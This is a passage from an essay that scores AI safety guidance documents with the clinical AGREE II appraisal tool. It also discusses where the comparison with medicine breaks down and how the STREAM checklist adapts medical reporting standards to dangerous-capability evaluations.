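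The percentages for editorial independence change much more easily because the domain has only two items, so small differences in this domain mean little. If the Forum had named its authors and their employers, it would have scored a 2 for competing interests, like the other two documents, and its percentage would have risen from 8% to 17%.

Affiliations deserve only a low score because they are a poor substitute for declared interests. The Berkeley profile lists Dan Hendrycks under a Berkeley laboratory, while the Singapore Consensus lists him under the Center for AI Safety. The difference is not deceptive, since Barrett and colleagues warn that some affiliations date from earlier work on the project. But an author's place of work doesn't tell readers enough about what the author might gain from a recommendation.

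### Real clinical guidelines can score badly too

Many clinical guidelines also fall short of the standard. *Clinical practice guidelines within the Southern African development community* reports AGREE II scores for 45 guidelines on HIV, malaria, pre-eclampsia, childhood diarrhoea and high blood pressure. The median score was 14% for rigour (range 5% to 44%) and 0% for editorial independence (range 0% to 50%). The median for clarity was 83%, so these guidelines typically gave clear instructions but hardly explained where the instructions came from.

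Different people scored the AI documents, so the percentages are only loosely comparable, but the Berkeley profile's 44% for rigour would equal the best of the 45. Much medical guidance also falls short, so it would be unfair to say that AI guidance fails to match what medicine achieves.

The same study separately checked whether each guideline agreed with the best evidence. AGREE II can't replace that check. The AGREE Next Steps Consortium acknowledges that the tool assesses the method behind a guideline, not whether the advice is clinically valid. A panel could document every step and still recommend a useless treatment, and a safety team could document every step and still recommend a useless test.

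### The other four domains

All three documents would do fairly well on scope and purpose. The Frontier Model Forum says its report leaves out methods for evaluating particular risks and implementing safeguards. Barrett and colleagues say which kinds of AI systems they cover, including research models that a company never plans to release. Their profile would lose some marks because it doesn't set out questions with a population, an intervention and an outcome.

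On stakeholder involvement, the Singapore document is probably the strongest of the three. Under AGREE II, a guideline should give each panel member's name, expertise, institution, location and role. The Singapore document lists people with their institutions and groups them by role, as steering committee members, writers, secretariat or other contributors. The Forum would score very low for listing nobody. The domain also covers the views of the public, which a panel can collect through surveys, focus groups or a review of existing research. Anyone can comment on public drafts, such as those from Berkeley, but the people who respond to a draft on AI risk management are unlikely to resemble the general population.

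The manual illustrates clarity with one specific and one vague recommendation about antibiotics. The specific one tells a doctor to give amoxicillin for seven days to a child of two or older whose middle-ear infection has hurt for more than three days. The vague one recommends antibiotics for "cases with an abnormal or complicated course". The Berkeley profile's advice to apply risk controls "as appropriate" is similarly vague. Its advice to try a restricted release before publishing an open model's weights is closer to the specific example, though it asks only for "a sufficient time period" between the two. The main points are at least easy to find, because the profile marks nine steps as high priority and the Singapore companion report numbers its ten principles.

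Applicability is the domain in which the Berkeley profile does best against the other two. It comes with a short introductory guide, a comparison with other standards and a trial application to existing models. The profile also predicts minimal costs for companies that only build products on someone else's model, but it gives no figure for frontier developers, who would bear most of the costs. According to the manual, a guideline should also include criteria that an auditor could use, such as a screening rate of 80% among people aged 50. None of the nine priority steps has such a numerical target.

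### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

AGREE II may not suit these documents. The AGREE Next Steps Consortium designed it for guidance on treating patients, not on organising health care. Advice to AI companies is often about organisation, such as who approves a release, so the scores above come partly from using the tool outside its intended range.

A more serious objection is that AI models change within months. The covid-19 panel showed that careful writers can work quickly, but the evidence itself can go out of date. A good trial of a steroid remains useful for decades because human bodies stay the same, whereas a good study of an AI model may tell us little about its successor. In GRADE's terms, the evidence becomes indirect when the next model arrives, so a panel would have to keep lowering its ratings even if nobody had made a mistake. Writers can reduce this problem by asking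 questions whose answers still apply to later models, such as whether outside testers find flaws that a company's staff miss.

The worst outcomes are also rare and few trials exist, which limits how certain any recommendation about catastrophic risk can be. A panel can still rate the certainty as very low.

The Frontier Model Forum gives its own reason that methods from other industries may not transfer. Aviation safety is mostly about unintentional failures, while AI developers also have to defend against people who deliberately misuse a model. A doctor can publish the right dose of an antibiotic without making the treatment less effective, but a company that publishes its whole method of detecting bioweapons questions helps attackers who read it avoid detection. Medicine's standard of openness is based on the assumption that publication is nearly always harmless, which is not true for some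 AI safeguards.

The benefit of some AI safeguards can depend on whether competitors adopt them too, whereas a doctor who prescribes the right drug usually helps her patient regardless of what other hospitals do. Google's framework, which the Forum quotes, warns that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and would-be attackers try one after another until they get help. A filter at one company stops hardly any attacks, while the same filter at all five might stop most. A clinical guideline usually needs one estimate of a treatment's benefit, but a guideline on this filter would need two, one for a company that acts alone and one for the whole industry. The first might be too small to justify using the filter.

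The small number of firms also makes it hard to find panel members without a conflict of interest. A committee on heart surgery can exclude every surgeon with a financial interest in a device and still find experts, but nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model works for, or recently worked for, one of a few competing firms. The organisers of the European code avoided this problem by consulting companies without letting them write the text.

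Finally, when a clinical panel makes a conditional recommendation, the patient decides whether to accept the treatment, based on their own values. If a panel makes one about releasing an AI model, the developer decides, although other people bear most of the risk and can't refuse it. This difference weakens the clinical analogy, but it is also an argument for stricter rules on conflicts of interest than medicine has, because the people at risk can't reject a biased recommendation.

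### What writers can do without trials

Most of these objections concern the evidence, but a writer with no trials can still name the authors and their interests, describe the search, report who disagreed and rate how certain each claim is. AGREE II already allows for advice based on opinion, and its raters check whether a panel that relied mainly on consensus "clearly stated and described" this.

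The Forum's report could have scored much higher without any new experiments. Its staff could have searched for studies by stated rules and rated what they found, explained how the six firms reached agreement and where they differed, sent the draft to outsiders and summarised the comments, set a review date, and declared the authors' interests and the members' influence on the text. If these changes raised each of the eight affected items to 6, while the scores for benefits and harms and for links to evidence stayed the same, rigour would rise from 17% to 73% and editorial independence from 8% to 83%. The search and the outside review would take real effort, but most of the other changes require only a few pages of text.

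Companies may speak less freely if the Forum publishes every objection under their names, but it could report how many companies objected and why without naming them.

At present, readers know only that a consensus is "emerging". If they learned that one of six firms opposed adding autonomous behaviour to the list of agreed risks because it thought the tests too unreliable, they would know which research might settle the dispute.

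### Emergency advice or expert opinion?

Perhaps it is fairer to compare AI safety guidance with the medical advice that panels write under pressure. The panel on steroids for covid-19 had eight randomised trials. A panel that met in March 2020, before those results existed, would have been more like the people writing AI guidance, with a new threat, a little indirect evidence and doctors who had to decide that day.

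Even this comparison fits only some AI questions. Medical emergencies produce patients who can take part in trials, so better advice soon replaces the early advice. Questions about cyber attacks follow this pattern to some extent, because attacks are frequent and researchers can simulate them safely. But evidence on whether a safeguard prevents a catastrophe may never arrive, so advice on that question will probably remain expert opinion.

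For catastrophic risks, the closer match is therefore guidance from a consensus conference, where specialists meet, discuss what they know and agree on a text. Implant dentists produce some of their guidance this way, and researchers still appraise it. *Methodological Quality of Consensus Guidelines in Implant Dentistry* applied AGREE II to such guidelines, and fairly included only those from conferences held after the tool became public in May 2009. AI guidance also meets that condition, since its writers have had the tool from the start.

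Given this comparison, readers should expect less certainty from a document such as the Singapore Consensus, but the same standard of reporting. If anything, reporting matters more when advice rests on opinion, because readers who can't check the data can only ask whose opinion it is and how many people disagreed.

### STREAM, a reporting standard with medical precedents

One part of AI safety has already borrowed from medicine. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They name CONSORT, the checklist for reporting randomised trials, as one of their precedents, and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier companies. They also provide example answers and a three-page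 template, which should help staff who write these reports under commercial deadlines.

Several of the items have close relatives in medical research.

| STREAM asks whether the report | Medical relative |
|---|---|
| States which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability | A threshold for a meaningful effect |
| Describes the people whose scores serve as a comparison, and how the testers recruited them | A description of the control group |
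| Gives the number of test runs and a measure of uncertainty | A confidence interval |
| States what would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether the testers registered this in advance | Trial registration |
| Describes notable disagreements about what the results mean | A record of dissent on a guideline panel |

Suppose a company reports that its model scored 60% on a biology test and that experts scored 50%. If the test had 40 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the model runs from about 45% to 75%, so the model may be no better than the experts. If the "experts" were three students, the comparison means even less. Readers can't discover either problem unless the company also reports the number of questions and who the experts were.

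The authors also adapted the medical model where it didn't fit. They ask how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, which reflects the speed of the AI industry. To keep dangerous details from attackers who read the report, they allow a developer to leave those details out if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. Writers of guidance could use the same arrangement for evidence that is too sensitive to publish.

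Like AGREE II, STREAM covers the quality of reporting but not the quality of the tests. It also depends on honest reporting. McCaslin and colleagues themselves note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, while patients faced a substantial heart risk. A checklist helps readers notice a missing answer, but it won't reveal that a company ran a second test and withheld the result, though embedded evaluators might.

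It is too early to tell whether STREAM has improved anything. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the checklist to three model reports to describe current practice, find specific improvements and learn which recommendations are difficult to follow. Developers had published all three reports before the checklist existed, so the results are a useful baseline. Somebody now has to score later reports from the same three companies and check whether the items that improved are on the checklist or whether the reports simply got longer.
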